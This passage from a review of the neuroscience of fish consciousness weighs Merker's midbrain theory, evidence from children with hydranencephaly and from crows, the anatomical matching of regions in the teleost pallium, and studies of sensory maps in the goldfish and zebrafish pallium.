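Merker therefore turns to hydranencephaly, a condition in which most of the cerebral hemispheres are missing at birth, for example because of a stroke in the womb, and fluid fills the space. Doctors have routinely classed children with the condition as vegetative. Merker thinks this reflects a theory about the cortex more than a proper examination of the children. Doctors see most of them in their first year, when they are often seriously ill. In 1999 Shewmon and colleagues assessed four children with the condition in much better circumstances and judged all four to be conscious by ordinary neurological criteria.

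To learn more, Merker joined an internet group for parents and carers and read over 26,000 of their messages. In 2004 Merker spent a week with five of the families, whose children were 10 months to 5 years old, and recorded four hours of video. The children smiled, laughed, fussed and cried in response to what was happening around them. They responded differently to familiar people and preferred particular toys, tunes or videos. An adult they knew could coax them from smiling to giggling and then to great excitement. Some kicked hanging trinkets to make a noise, or used switches to turn on a favourite toy.

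They also had absence seizures, which in other patients cause a brief loss of consciousness. The child stops responding for a few seconds and then returns to normal, a change parents easily notice. Merker considers this weighty evidence that the children are conscious, presumably because a child who was never conscious could not lose consciousness. But the parents see only a lapse in responsiveness, which could happen in a child who felt nothing before or after it.

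The children usually have some cortex left, which might explain what they can do. Merker replies that the remnants are often scarred or disconnected, and that they are in the wrong places to explain the children's abilities. Part of the visual cortex commonly survives and the auditory cortex rarely does, yet the children generally hear better than they see. This is because the condition often damages the optic nerves but leaves the hearing pathways of the brainstem intact. Merker also cites a girl, described by the neurologist Eduard Gamper in 1926, who smiled even though her thalamus was not functional and an autopsy found no neural tissue above it.

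This is a good answer to the objection about leftover cortex, but it doesn't show that the behaviour involves experience. *Consciousness is more than wakefulness* (2007), a commentary on Merker's article, points out that neither these children nor rats without a cortex seem to need reflective consciousness for what they do. Merker can accept this, because he defines consciousness as any experience at all, whether or not the subject reflects on it. A harder objection is that a brainstem could produce smiles and laughter without any experience. The children's preferences and use of switches are stronger evidence than their smiles, because they depend on what each child has learned. But people can also learn some associations unconsciously, and much of the evidence is informal observation by people who knew and cared about the children.

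A brain that grows without a cortex might also organise itself differently, with the brainstem taking on work it would not normally do. Merker sees no need to assume this. Even if it happened, the children would still be relevant to fish, which also grow up without a neocortex.

### How a midbrain could give an animal a point of view

Merker's theory is about how an animal decides what to do next. To do this well, the animal has to combine senses that locate things in different ways. Touch is located on the skin and images on the retina, and an image shifts whenever the eyes move, even if nothing outside has moved. The optic tectum handles this by stacking maps of the different senses in layers, so that neurons above and below one another respond to the same direction in space. Signals about balance and movement probably help keep the picture stable as the animal moves. Merker describes the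 tectum as the only site in the brain with this arrangement, and thinks it includes every sense an animal uses to turn quickly towards things. Depending on the species, these include pain, infrared, electric fields and echolocation.

The tectum also helps to select a target. *Selective attention without a neocortex* (Krauzlis, Bogadhi and colleagues, 2017) describes how this works in birds, where the tectum is connected to two small clusters of neurons called the isthmic nuclei. When something activates one spot on the map, the first cluster inhibits the rest of the map. The second sends signals back to the active spot and strengthens the visual input there. The strongest stimulus therefore suppresses responses to the others while its own signal grows, and some neurons in a barn owl's tectum change their response abruptly when a different stimulus becomes the strongest. Frogs have a similar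 arrangement. A frog with damage to part of its isthmic nuclei ignores both prey and threats in the corresponding part of its visual field.

Experiments on zebrafish larvae show that the tectum plays a comparable role in a teleost. Damage to it impairs hunting and escape, but the larvae still respond normally when the whole visual background moves. Destroying one group of tectal neurons makes larvae tend to avoid small objects that they would otherwise approach, and activating the same neurons makes an approach more likely. More tectal neurons respond to small objects when a larva is hungry, so the tectum's response depends on what the fish needs as well as on what it sees.

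Krauzlis and colleagues also describe experiments with archerfish, which knock down insects with a jet of water. The fish hit a target faster when a cue has shown where it is likely to appear, even if the cue is only a coloured square in the middle of the screen. Human attention shows the same effect. However, these experiments did not test how much of the archerfish's performance depends on the tectum.

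The tectum works with the reticular formation to turn a choice into a movement. The reticular formation is a network of neurons that runs through the midbrain and hindbrain and helps to control turning movements. In fish, the connections between the two run in both directions. If surgeons cut a frog's tectum off from the motor circuits on one side, the frog still notices prey everywhere but no longer turns accurately towards prey on one side. Merker adds that, in all vertebrates, the neurons that directly drive the muscles lie in the midbrain or below. The forebrain can influence behaviour only through this narrow region, which makes the region a sensible place for final decisions.

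The deeper layers of the tectum also connect with two regions involved in motivation. The hypothalamus regulates needs such as hunger, and the periaqueductal grey, a part of the midbrain, is involved in defence, aggression, sex and responses to pain. The basal ganglia, deep in the forebrain, send signals about possible actions. Merker calls the relationship between targets, actions and needs the "selection triangle". Each affects the others. The best target depends on what the animal needs and how its body is positioned, and the best action depends on the target.

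Merker proposes that the vertebrate brain solves this problem by simulating a body, the world around it, and feelings that favour one choice over another, all in one space. The space has an origin, which Merker calls the ego-centre. People seem to look out at the world from a single point behind the bridge of the nose, and Merker thinks this is how the origin appears from the inside. An animal whose brain worked this way would have a point of view.

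Breathing illustrates why some processes would become conscious and others would not. We normally breathe without noticing. But if the gases in the blood reach dangerous levels, we feel a desperate need for air, because we may have to do something about our surroundings, such as clear an obstruction or climb out of a pit full of carbon dioxide. On this account, consciousness does not require much intelligence or a large brain. Unlike Rose, Merker thinks it depends on having the right connections and not on the amount of tissue.

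The neurologist Todd Feinberg and the biologist Jon Mallatt reach a similar conclusion about fish, but put more emphasis on the brain's maps. They argue that consciousness began more than 500 million years ago, when early vertebrates evolved detailed maps that preserve the layout of the world or the body. In fish, they place these conscious maps mainly in the tectum. Woodruff draws on both theories and holds that a fish experiences what its tectum represents as mental images. According to Woodruff, this requires the tectum to represent the visual world accurately and its local neurons to be able to strengthen or weaken incoming signals.

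### Objections to the midbrain theory

Key's main objection to the tectum as a basis for experience is that it lacks the local and long-range loops that bind information in the cortex. Key also points out that the tectum performs much the same functions in fish, frogs, birds and mammals, such as orienting and detecting the direction of movement. Key thinks it would be strange if the fish tectum also contained hidden circuits for distinct feelings of heat, cold, cutting or stabbing.

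The claim about loops is doubtful when stated that broadly. The tectum exchanges signals with the isthmic nuclei in birds and frogs, and with the reticular formation in fish. In mammals it also produces fast, synchronised rhythms, which some researchers think bind information in the cortex. Merker describes it as the only place outside the cortex where these rhythms behave as they do within it. Key could still reply that the tectum has nothing like the many visual areas that exchange signals across the human cortex. But this difference matters only if experience needs many specialised areas and not only feedback, which Key would have to show.

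David Edelman (2007), in *Consciousness without corticocentrism*, agrees with Merker that an animal could be conscious without a cortex, but argues that consciousness depended on the evolution of complex interactions like those between the mammalian thalamus and cortex. On this view, a tectum alone would not be enough, but a tectum combined with a pallium might be, and in teleosts the two are connected in both directions. Husband, who studies bird brains, thinks Woodruff makes a good case that these connections are complex enough to support something like sentience.

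In *Animal sentience? Neuroscience has no answers* (Gutfreund, 2017), the neurobiologist Yoram Gutfreund objects that Woodruff shows that fish meet the requirements, but not that animals that meet them are conscious. He argues that nothing about the neurons in a map, or how they connect, shows that the map goes with experience, and that we connect the two because we ourselves experience an orderly world. He considers such requirements unfalsifiable, since no observation could show that an animal met them yet felt nothing.

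Gutfreund also doubts that the tectum holds an accurate picture of the world. Research, mostly on birds but also on fish, suggests that the tectum's output layers mark only the positions of things that matter for behaviour. This is more of a problem for Feinberg and Mallatt than for Merker, who supposes that the earliest version of the system was little more than a map of directions on which moving things showed up. The complaint that nobody has tested the requirements applies to all of them, and equally to Key's list of cortical features.

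Merker does make one prediction that researchers can test in people. One conscious content should never replace another without the involvement of the midbrain system, even if the eyes stay still. In a 2006 brain-imaging study by Watkins and colleagues, the same stimuli sometimes produced an illusion that combined sight and sound and sometimes did not. The superior colliculus was active when people were aware of the illusion, as Merker predicted. This doesn't show that the colliculus produces awareness, because the colliculus also receives signals from much of the visual cortex and could have been responding to a change there.

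### What crows show about layers

The evidence from birds concerns the pallium rather than the midbrain. In *A neural correlate of sensory consciousness in a corvid bird*, Nieder, Wagener and Rinnert (2020) looked for neural activity that matched what a crow reported seeing rather than what was on the screen. They recorded from the nidopallium caudolaterale (NCL), a part of the bird pallium that functions similarly to the mammalian prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and decisions.

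Wagener and Nieder (2024) describe the task in *Conscious Experience of Stimulus Presence and Absence Is Actively Encoded by Neurons*. Two young carrion crows learned to hold their heads still in front of a screen. After a short wait, a grey square appeared for 0.3 seconds in half of the trials, and the screen stayed black in the other half. The brightest squares were easy to see, but the faintest were so dim that the crows reported them only about half the time. The screen then stayed black for 2.5 seconds, until a coloured signal showed the crow how to answer. If it had seen a square, red meant move its head and blue meant keep still. If it had seen nothing, the colours meant the opposite.

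Because of this rule, a crow had to remember whether it had seen a square without yet knowing what movement it would need to make. Activity during the delay could therefore reflect what the crow had seen, or thought it had seen, but not a plan to move. The birds completed 40,995 trials in 78 sessions.

The team recorded 488 neurons, of which 262 responded differently depending on whether there was a square. *The conscious crow* (Güntürkün, 2021) divides these 262 into two groups. The first group fired soon after the square appeared, and their activity depended mainly on how bright it was. The second group fired mostly during the delay, and their activity predicted what the crow would report. They responded as if there had been no square when the crow missed a faint one, and as if there had been a square when it wrongly reported one. According to *Awareness and consciousness in humans and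 animals*, the early response came about 225 milliseconds after the square appeared, and activity linked to the crow's answer followed between about 380 and 1,000 milliseconds.

In the later analysis, Wagener and Nieder found that some neurons became more active when a crow reported seeing a square and others when it reported seeing none. The two signals were similar in strength and timing. So the NCL represents "nothing there" partly through increased activity, at least when a crow has to report that it saw nothing.

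Researchers use similar results in humans and monkeys as evidence about consciousness, so it would be inconsistent to dismiss the crow results only because they come from a bird. Gutfreund (2024), in *Neuroscience of animal consciousness*, questions whether such results are evidence of consciousness in any animal. The crow makes a perceptual decision, which means it settles on one answer when the evidence is unclear. Any animal that does this must have some brain activity that differs between the two answers, even if it feels nothing. Gutfreund notes that other researchers have found such activity in other species without calling it a sign of consciousness. Nieder and colleagues admit that it is unclear whether crows have phenomenal consciousness. Their results are good evidence of access consciousness, because the crow keeps the information available and uses it flexibly.

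In 2020, Stacho and colleagues used polarised light to trace the direction of individual fibres in the bird pallium, where anatomists had long seen only clusters of neurons. They found that its sensory areas have layers and columns, with a small circuit that repeats across them. Maldarelli and Güntürkün (2025), in *Conscious birds*, report that the NCL has no such organisation and consists of clusters. They suggest that layers help with sensory processing, because they let the brain analyse several features of a scene while keeping its spatial layout, but are not needed for conscious processing.

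Whether this follows depends on where in the brain experience arises. According to global neuronal workspace theory, a stimulus becomes conscious when signals about it spread from a specialised area to a central network that makes them available to the rest of the brain. The NCL is a good candidate for part of this network because it is a major hub in the bird pallium, with dense connections to other hubs and to the sensory areas. If the theory is right, the part of a crow's brain most closely linked to its reports may contribute to experience without having layers. Recurrent processing theory instead holds that feedback within the sensory areas is enough for visual experience, and that the wider network is needed only for knowing and reporting what one sees. On that theory, a crow's visual experience might arise in the parts of its pallium that most resemble a cortex.

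Maldarelli and Güntürkün judge that birds largely have the anatomy that both theories require. They add that the recordings don't show which theory is right, partly because nobody has tested what happens when feedback in the crow's brain stops. Birds are therefore strong evidence that a brain can support flexible reports without a six-layered neocortex, and weaker evidence that experience needs no layers at all.

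How much this tells us about fish also depends on how consciousness evolved. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived about 320 million years ago. According to Güntürkün, Nieder and colleagues consider whether birds and mammals inherited the basis of consciousness from that ancestor or evolved it separately. The ancestors of teleosts branched off earlier, more than 400 million years ago, so if the basis of consciousness first appeared in the ancestor of birds and mammals, fish would not necessarily share it. If consciousness evolved more than once, another group, such as fish, might have evolved it too, but only evidence from that group could show that it had.

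The relevant network may be older than the mammal and bird lineages. Maldarelli and Güntürkün describe a proposal by Zacks and colleagues, based on the brains of the main groups of jawed fish, that the counterpart of the hippocampus served as the global workspace in early vertebrates. Other parts of the brain would have taken over this role later in mammals and birds. Teleosts have a counterpart of the hippocampus in the pallium, so under this proposal we would look for their workspace there rather than in a counterpart of the neocortex.

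## Is the fish pallium divided into distinct regions with sensory maps?

The proposal that fish have a global workspace in the hippocampus depends on anatomists having correctly identified the part of the fish pallium that corresponds to the hippocampus. They identify it by looking for homology, or correspondence through common descent. Key's first two requirements for experience are that the senses have separate regions and that those regions contain topographic maps. A fish could have such maps without a counterpart of the neocortex, or the reverse. Homology is still useful because it suggests what a region might do and which mammalian regions to compare it with.

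### How anatomists match regions

In the embryos of frogs, chicks and mice, the pallium has four divisions. In mammals, the medial pallium develops into the hippocampus, the dorsal pallium into the neocortex and the lateral pallium into the olfactory cortex. The ventral pallium forms part of the amygdala, a group of cell clusters important in fear. These names describe positions in a mammal's brain, but eversion rearranges the pallium of a fish. The fish counterpart of the medial pallium may therefore be on the outer side of each lobe, and that of the ventral pallium may be beside the midline.

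Since position is a poor guide, anatomists also compare connections, gene activity and the effects of damage. Lal and Kawakami use all of these to argue that Dm corresponds to the basolateral amygdala. The basolateral amygdala is the main entry point for sensory signals in the mammalian amygdala, and Dm also receives signals from several senses. The basolateral amygdala exchanges signals with the hippocampus, and Dm receives fibres from Dl, the likely counterpart of the hippocampus. Most neurons in both regions use the excitatory transmitter glutamate, and both regions have the same type of cannabinoid receptor. Damage to Dm interferes with learning to avoid danger.

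The match between Dm and part of the mammalian amygdala isn't perfect. Dm sends many fibres directly to the hypothalamus, whereas in mammals the signals that control fear responses leave mainly through another part of the amygdala. Researchers have traced taste signals to Dm in goldfish and trout, but did not find the same connection in a study of zebrafish. Both connections and the use of a gene can change during evolution, so a match is more convincing when several kinds of evidence agree. Even a good match does not guarantee that two regions do the same job.

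### The hippocampus and the amygdala

Karoubi, Segev and Wullimann (2016), in *The Brain of the Archerfish Toxotes chatareus*, describe a growing consensus that Dm corresponds to the pallial amygdala (the part that comes from the pallium) and that at least the lower part of Dl corresponds to the hippocampus. Studies of distantly related teleosts, including goldfish and trout, support both matches. The exact boundaries are less certain, as some anatomists have matched only the lower part of Dl with the hippocampus and others only the upper part.

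Ganz, Kroehne and colleagues (2015), in *Subdivisions of the adult zebrafish pallium based on molecular marker analysis*, used gene activity to test such matches. They stained thin slices of adult zebrafish brain to show where six genes were active. In other vertebrates, these genes mark particular parts of the developing or adult pallium. The patterns divided the zebrafish pallium into Dm, Dl, Dc and Dp, with separate upper and lower parts of Dl.

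In frog, chick and mouse embryos, the gene *Tbr1* is active in the ventral pallium but *Emx1* is not. A zebrafish version of *Tbr1* is active throughout the pallium, so Ganz and colleagues looked for an area where the *emx* genes were inactive. They found none in Dm, where *emx3* is active. Dm could therefore correspond to the lateral pallium alone or to the lateral and ventral pallium combined. But mice and chickens have lost the *Emx3* gene, so a pattern that identifies the ventral pallium in them may not do so in fish. Ganz and colleagues still match Dm with the pallial amygdala, because both the lateral and the ventral pallium contribute to that amygdala region in land vertebrates.

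Comparisons between fish and mammal brains can depend heavily on a single marker gene, such as *Prox1*. In adult mice, strong *Prox1* activity is limited to the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus. Ganz and colleagues found the Prox1 protein only towards the rear of the upper part of Dl, and suggested that this area corresponds to the dentate gyrus. But *Spatially resolved cell atlas of the teleost telencephalon and deep homology*, the 2024 study of cichlids, found little *prox1* activity in a similar part of Dl, and no wider resemblance between that part and the dentate gyrus. Either the species differ or the original match was wrong.

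Anatomists have used the protein parvalbumin to tell Dl from Dm in zebrafish, but it has the same problem. The cichlid study found parvalbumin gene activity in both divisions, although RNA and protein levels do not always match. *A cross-species atlas platform for comparative neuroscience in teleost fish* (2026) reports the protein in the pallium of larval zebrafish but not of larval medaka, a small Japanese fish. It describes its outlines of Dm, Dc and Dl as tentative.

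These disagreements are more about finer boundaries than about the broad matches. They also suggest that the counterpart of a mammalian structure in fish may not be a single block of tissue. In *The Zebrafish Amygdaloid Complex*, for example, Porter and Mueller (2020) identify thirteen territories that together make up the zebrafish amygdala, some of them outside the pallium.

### Is there a counterpart of the neocortex?

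The neocortex develops from the dorsal pallium. Anatomists have proposed several parts of the fish pallium as candidates for the counterpart of this region, though fish may not have one.

| Candidate | Reason for the match | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Dc | Its gene activity differs from that of its neighbours, and it may have its own stretch of ventricular lining | It may only be the deeper part of the divisions around it |
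| Dd | It lies on top of the pallium, between Dm and Dl | It is clear in medaka but hard to identify in zebrafish |
| Sensory zones of Dm and Dl | They receive sight, sound, touch and taste signals, as the neocortex does | The signals take a different route, and other evidence links Dm to the amygdala |
| Upper part of Dl | Some of its cells resemble mammalian cortical cells in their gene activity | Similar gene activity does not always mean common descent |

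Dc seems an unlikely candidate because it lies in the core of the lobe, while the neocortex lies on the surface. Its supporters argue that Dc begins at the surface and that faster growth on either side then buries most of it. Karoubi and colleagues describe a narrow stalk of Dc that still reaches the surface near the front of the archerfish's pallium, and call this potentially the most controversial point in their description. Ganz and colleagues also favour Dc, but allow that it could be a displaced Dd. They note that Folgueira's team watched the zebrafish telencephalon form over the first five days and did not see Dc move inwards, so any movement must happen later.

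Comparing whole cells avoids relying on a few genes. The cichlid study used the researchers' earlier measurements of gene activity in 33,674 individual cell nuclei from 38 fish. Those measurements let them sort the cells into types but didn't show where each type was in the brain. To find out, they laid seven thin slices of telencephalon, from two adult males, on slides covered with tiny spots that capture RNA. Each spot covered about nine cells. By combining the two data sets, they estimated which cell types each part of the brain contained.

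To compare the cichlid with mice, turtles, songbirds and axolotls, the team used a program that allows for changes in the genes themselves over hundreds of millions of years. The main matches in the pallium were:

- **Lowest part of Dl:** CA3, a part of the mouse hippocampus, and a similar region in turtles.
- **Next part up:** the subiculum, which links the hippocampus with the cortex.
- **Upper part of Dl:** the retrosplenial and cingulate cortex, which lie between the hippocampus and the six-layered neocortex.
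- **Part of Dm near the midline:** a turtle region that resembles the mammalian pallial amygdala.
- **Dp:** the turtle's olfactory cortex. The mouse's olfactory cortex was also the closest match in that species, but the result fell short of the team's statistical threshold.

The three matches in Dl are more convincing together than separately, because they occur in the same order as in a mouse. They are also good evidence that fish have something related to cortex. But they most resemble mesocortex, the transitional tissue next to the hippocampus, rather than the sensory areas in Key's argument.

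One result seems to point to a sensory area. When the team compared whole regions instead of individual cell types, the upper part of Dl was most similar to the mouse's visual cortex. In turtles, though, the whole region best matched the anterior dorsal ventricular ridge, which develops from the ventral pallium, while most of the cell types in upper Dl best matched those in a different turtle region, which develops from the dorsal pallium, as the neocortex does. The two methods therefore suggest different ancestries. Cells that do similar work may come to use similar genes even if they develop from different tissue, so the match with visual cortex is weak evidence of common descent.

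Other atlases support parts of this picture. *A telencephalon cell type atlas for goldfish reveals diversity in the evolution* (Tibi, Hayun and colleagues, 2023) reports elements of a hippocampal formation across the goldfish pallium, and close similarities between the neurons of goldfish and zebrafish. *A single-cell transcriptome atlas of the maturing zebrafish telencephalon* (2023) covers about 64,000 cells from larvae and adults and identifies nine main types of neuron in the pallium. Some have counterparts in mice, while other types occur in only one of the two species.

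Whether fish have a counterpart to the neocortex is still disputed. How much the answer matters for consciousness depends on the argument. If Rose is right that only a neocortex could produce experience, a counterpart in fish would at least show that they have related tissue. Key and Woodruff both argue about what the pallium can do, and they treat homology only as a clue to that.

### Are the divisions real?

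Anatomists could draw boundaries through tissue that is much the same everywhere. In *Epigenetically distinct synaptic architecture in clonal compartments in the teleostean dorsal pallium*, Isoe, Nakamura and colleagues (2023) tested whether the boundaries match how the brain grows. They bred medaka in which a brief heat shock to the embryo made the descendants of a few random stem cells fluoresce green instead of red. Once the fish were adults, the team made their brains transparent and looked for groups of green cells, each group descended from the same early stem cells.

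Isoe and colleagues found 523 groups of green cells in 81 brains. Groups in the subpallium often mixed with red cells, but groups in the pallium usually stayed together and did not cross from one region into another. The researchers estimate that about 50 such compartments make up the medaka pallium. The divisions between regions therefore reflect separate families of cells and are not just boundaries chosen by anatomists.

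The most clearly separated region in the medaka pallium is Dd2, a part of Dd with a visible boundary of cells around it. Cells can use a gene more easily where the DNA is loosely packed. In Dd2, the DNA is especially loosely packed around genes for synapses, the connections between neurons, and the region has a high density of synapses. This suggests that Dd2 does something its neighbours do not, although the experiment did not show what.

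Zebrafish have no such obvious Dd, so a description of "the fish pallium" based on zebrafish alone would omit one of the most distinctive parts of the medaka pallium. Karoubi and colleagues describe the zebrafish pallium as relatively simple for a teleost, with fewer zones than an archerfish's. Gebhardt (2026), in *Laminated structure in the goby telencephalon*, reports a layered area in four families of goby that does not appear in about 200 other ray-finned species. This variation makes it risky to generalise from a few species, especially to claim that all fish lack some feature, since one exception would disprove the claim.

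### Mapping the goldfish pallium

A pallium with distinct regions could still lack orderly sensory maps. Ocaña and colleagues describe the traditional view that mammals and birds have such maps in the pallium, while fish have weak ones or none. Even Feinberg and Mallatt, who think fish are conscious, have accepted this view. Earlier researchers had traced fibres and recorded electrical activity in the pallium, but found only indirect evidence of some order.

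To look for maps directly, the team removed the skull above the telencephalon of anaesthetised goldfish 10 to 11 centimetres long and spread a voltage-sensitive dye over the exposed surface. The dye dims when neurons become more active. After the fish recovered from the anaesthetic, the team paralysed their muscles with a drug so that movement would not blur the images. A camera filmed the right side of the pallium at 200 frames a second while the fish received stimuli, mostly on the left. The team averaged 16 trials to separate the response from background noise.

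To isolate each sense, they covered the right eye in the visual tests and enclosed the light near the left eye in an opaque tube. Before the taste tests, they cut the nerve tracts from the olfactory bulbs so that the fish could not respond to the smell. In four fish, they applied drugs that block receptors for glutamate, the main excitatory transmitter in the pallium. This greatly reduced the responses to every sense, which shows that the signals came mainly from communication between neurons and not from an artefact of the dye.

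| Stimulus | Number of fish | Area that responded | Order within the area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touch at different points from head to tail | 6 | Dm4, nearer the midline | Head nearest the midline, tail furthest out |
| Tones from 100 to 2,000 hertz | 6 | Dm4, further out, overlapping the touch area | Low notes nearest the midline, high notes furthest out |
| Salt, sugar, acid and bitter quinine | 12, in two groups of 6 | Dm3 | Acid nearest the midline, salt furthest out, sugar furthest forward |
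| Flash of red light | 6 | Dld2 | Not tested |

The maps of touch and sound are the most important results. The team touched the fish with a small metal pin at up to six points along the flank and found the spot on the pallium where the response was strongest. As the pin moved towards the tail, that spot moved outwards from the midline. A straight-line relationship with the pin's position on the body accounted for about 76% of the variation in the spot's position (a correlation of 0.87). For the pitch of a tone, the figure was about 69% (a correlation of 0.83).

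These relationships are strong, but they describe only the peak of each response. To draw the maps, the researchers kept only the places where the signal reached at least 80% of its maximum, and even these overlapped. The full response to a touch began near the midline and then spread across Dm4. A touch near the tail therefore excites much of the same tissue as a touch near the head, but the activity is strongest in a different place. The rest of the brain could still use such a map to locate the touch, because neurons can compare levels of activity across a region. Nobody has yet tested whether a goldfish uses this information.

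The taste map is coarser. Each taste produced its strongest response at a different spot in Dm3, so the region separates tastes to some extent. But tastes have no natural order, unlike positions along the body or pitches of sound, and the result does not show that the region arranges them along a continuous line.

The front part of Dm, Dm1, did not respond to any of the stimuli. Ocaña and colleagues also gave four fish brief electric shocks of increasing strength under the skin. Dm4, a sensory area, responded to all of the shocks, and more strongly to stronger ones, but Dm2, which is next to Dm1, responded only to the higher intensities. They suggest that Dm4 represents features such as the location and strength of a stimulus, while Dm2 may represent how unpleasant or important it is.

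This interpretation is plausible, partly because other work from the same laboratory links Dm2 to learning about unpleasant events. The imaging is weaker evidence, since a region that needs more input to become active might respond only to strong shocks, whether or not it has anything to do with unpleasantness. Dm2 also responded weakly and briefly in the mild-touch experiment, about 85 milliseconds after Dm4, so the claim that it responds only to intense stimulation depends on the shock test in four fish.

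### How much of Key's claim survives?

Key's argument depends on the fish pallium lacking separate sensory regions and maps. The goldfish results contradict this for touch, sound and taste. Each activates a particular area in much the same place in every fish, and the areas for touch and sound have an internal order. The borders of these areas line up with visible grooves on the surface. They also line up with changes in the size and spacing of the cells, except at the border between touch and sound within Dm4, where the team found no clear change in the tissue.

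No one has shown how separate sensory areas must be to give different senses different feelings. Key could argue that overlapping areas are not separate enough, but in Key's own example, the insula's responses to heat and pinpricks differ only in degree. If a mammal can have experiences despite some overlap, overlap alone cannot rule them out in a goldfish.

Key's case is stronger for vision, the sense on which the claim of diffuse processing mostly relied. Ocaña and colleagues found that a flash of light activated only Dld2, not the areas in front of or behind it, so the signal did not spread across the whole surface. But they used a single light in one position. To find a map of the visual field, they would have had to show lights in different places and check whether the active spot moved. They also found only one visual area, whereas Key asks for several connected ones. The experiment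 therefore shows where some visual signals arrive, but not whether the pallium preserves the layout of what the fish sees.

The method may also have missed activity below the surface. The dye was strongest in the top 200 micrometres of tissue and had faded to less than a quarter of its maximum by 400 micrometres. The recordings by Ocaña and colleagues therefore provide little evidence about Dc, the deep division that some anatomists consider the best counterpart of the neocortex. Dc could contain further maps, or signals from different senses could mix there completely.

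Each camera pixel covered about a twentieth of a millimetre, and the researchers smoothed the images over five-by-five-pixel squares. This resolution is fine enough to show a map but not the activity of individual neurons. An area that appears to serve one sense might therefore contain many neurons that respond to others, if their combined activity is too weak to dominate the average.

### A second species

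In the same month, Trinh, Ostenrath and colleagues (2026) published a closer look at individual neurons in young zebrafish, *Hierarchical sensory processing in zebrafish thalamocortical-like circuits*. They measured responses to light and vibration in the pallium and in the preglomerular complex, which supplies most of these signals to the pallium. According to Norwegian SciTech News' *The other road to a mind* (2026), the researchers held fish less than three weeks old in clear gel, with an opening for water to reach the mouth, and used a microscope to watch neurons throughout the forebrain. They showed the fish a flash of red light, sent a faint vibration through the water, or did both together.

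The fibres from the preglomerular complex carried signals from the two senses to different parts of the pallium, in an orderly arrangement. An earlier abstract of the work, *Thalamocortical-like circuits transform*, reports a more direct test in brains removed from the body, in which stimulating the complex activated limited zones in Dl and Dm. This agrees with the goldfish results, at least in showing that signals from different senses go to different areas.

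The pallium's own neurons were less specialised. Towards the back, many neurons responded to only one of the senses. Further forward, some neurons responded to either sense, while others did not respond to a flash or a vibration alone but responded strongly to both together. Their response to the combination was greater than the sum of their separate responses, so they seemed to detect that the two had happened at once.

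Trinh and colleagues compare this with the mammalian cortex, where early areas mostly handle one sense and later areas combine several. Key also wanted evidence that the pallium combines separate signals. Neurons that detect coincidences are some evidence of that, but they do not show that the fish experiences the flash and the vibration as one event. According to Norwegian SciTech News, nobody has yet tested how these neurons affect a fish's behaviour. Emre Yaksi, who leads the laboratory, says "I don't argue that a fish has the equivalent of a mammalian cortex".

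"Topographic" has two meanings here. In goldfish, neighbouring places in Dm4 respond most strongly to neighbouring parts of the body. In zebrafish, neurons are arranged by which senses they respond to and how they combine them. The zebrafish study used a single flash and a single vibration, so it could not show whether the pallium also maps the body or the visual field. It confirms in a second species that the senses arrive in different regions, but the evidence for maps of touch and pitch still comes from one laboratory's work with goldfish.

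### More like the insula than a primary sensory area

Ocaña and colleagues argue that Dm is not the fish's version of the sensory neocortex, even though it contains sensory maps. Sensory signals reach Dm mainly through the preglomerular complex, not the thalamus, and the areas within Dm overlap more than those of a typical primary sensory cortex. Dm also has extensive connections with the hypothalamus and with pathways from the internal organs, and fish can still tell stimuli apart after losing it.

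They think Dm as a whole resembles the limbic networks of the mammalian brain, which connect sensation with emotion and motivation. They compare Dm3 and Dm4 with the insula, which combines taste, touch, sound and signals from inside the body in partly overlapping areas. They compare Dm2 with regions that help to judge how good or bad something is, including the amygdala and the anterior cingulate cortex. They don't think Dm is simply an amygdala, because an amygdala does not usually contain orderly maps of sound or the body, and Dm3 and Dm4 respond to neutral stimuli as well as threatening ones.

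They make a similar argument about vision. Dld2 receives visual signals, but fish do not need Dld for simple visual discriminations, and the wider region also receives signals from the lateral line. They find the closest parallel in the retrosplenial cortex, which helps a mammal work out where it is from what it sees. The cichlid atlas draws much the same comparison, based on the genes active in cells in the upper part of Dl. The two studies used different species and divided Dl differently, so they may not describe exactly the same tissue. But agreement between such different methods makes the comparison more credible than either result alone.

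Ocaña and colleagues compare functions, and leave open whether fish and mammals inherited these arrangements from a common ancestor or evolved them separately. Key's argument doesn't depend on the answer. A resemblance to the insula matters more, because Key gives the insula an important role in human pain. If Dm works like an insula, the lack of a typical primary sensory cortex would be a poor reason to deny that fish feel pain.

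Having an insula-like region would not show that fish feel pain, since the man who lost both insulae could still report pain and emotions. The comparison also relies on broad features, such as which senses a region receives and how much the areas for different senses overlap. The imaging did not show whether Dm3 and Dm4 process those signals as an insula does, or what they send to the rest of the brain.

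## How do the senses reach the pallium, and does the route resemble the mammalian thalamus?

Rose thinks consciousness requires two-way connections between the thalamus and the neocortex. According to Woodruff, critics of fish sentience also argue that the fish thalamus does not give the pallium the orderly sensory input that experience requires. But most of a teleost's senses reach the pallium through the preglomerular complex, so the critics need to show that this complex cannot perform the same role as the mammalian thalamus.

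### From the eye to the pallium

In goldfish and zebrafish, most nerve fibres from the eye end in the upper layers of the optic tectum. Neurons deeper in the tectum pick up the signals through long dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its input. These neurons send fibres to the lateral nucleus of the preglomerular complex, which sends fibres to Dl on the same side of the brain.

Bloch and colleagues checked each step in zebrafish with tracers, substances that spread along nerve fibres. A tracer placed in the tectum reached fibre endings in the lateral nucleus. Tracers placed in the lateral nucleus spread back to cell bodies deep in the tectum and forward to fibre endings in Dl. The team also used a line of zebrafish in which about 200 neurons on each side of the complex glow green, along with the fibres they send to Dl.

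Mammals have two main visual routes, and the fish route resembles the one that passes through the midbrain.

| Route | Path from the eye |
|---|---|
| Mammals, direct to the thalamus | Lateral geniculate nucleus of the thalamus, then primary visual cortex |
| Mammals, through the midbrain | Superior colliculus, then another part of the thalamus (the pulvinar in primates), then other visual areas |
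| Teleosts | Optic tectum, then lateral preglomerular nucleus, then Dl |

Teleosts may have nothing like the direct route. *What is the Thalamus in Zebrafish?* (Mueller, 2012) considers the best candidate, the anterior nucleus of the fish thalamus, which receives fibres straight from the eye. But this nucleus sends its own fibres to the subpallium, and its neurons are inhibitory, whereas the relay neurons of the lateral geniculate nucleus are excitatory.

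The missing route could matter because it leads to the primary visual cortex, the area damaged in people with blindsight. A critic could argue that fish have only the kind of pathway that guides these people's guesses. But the other visual areas of a human brain normally work with constant input from the primary visual cortex, so their failure to produce reportable sight without it does not show what a midbrain route can support in an animal that never had the other route.

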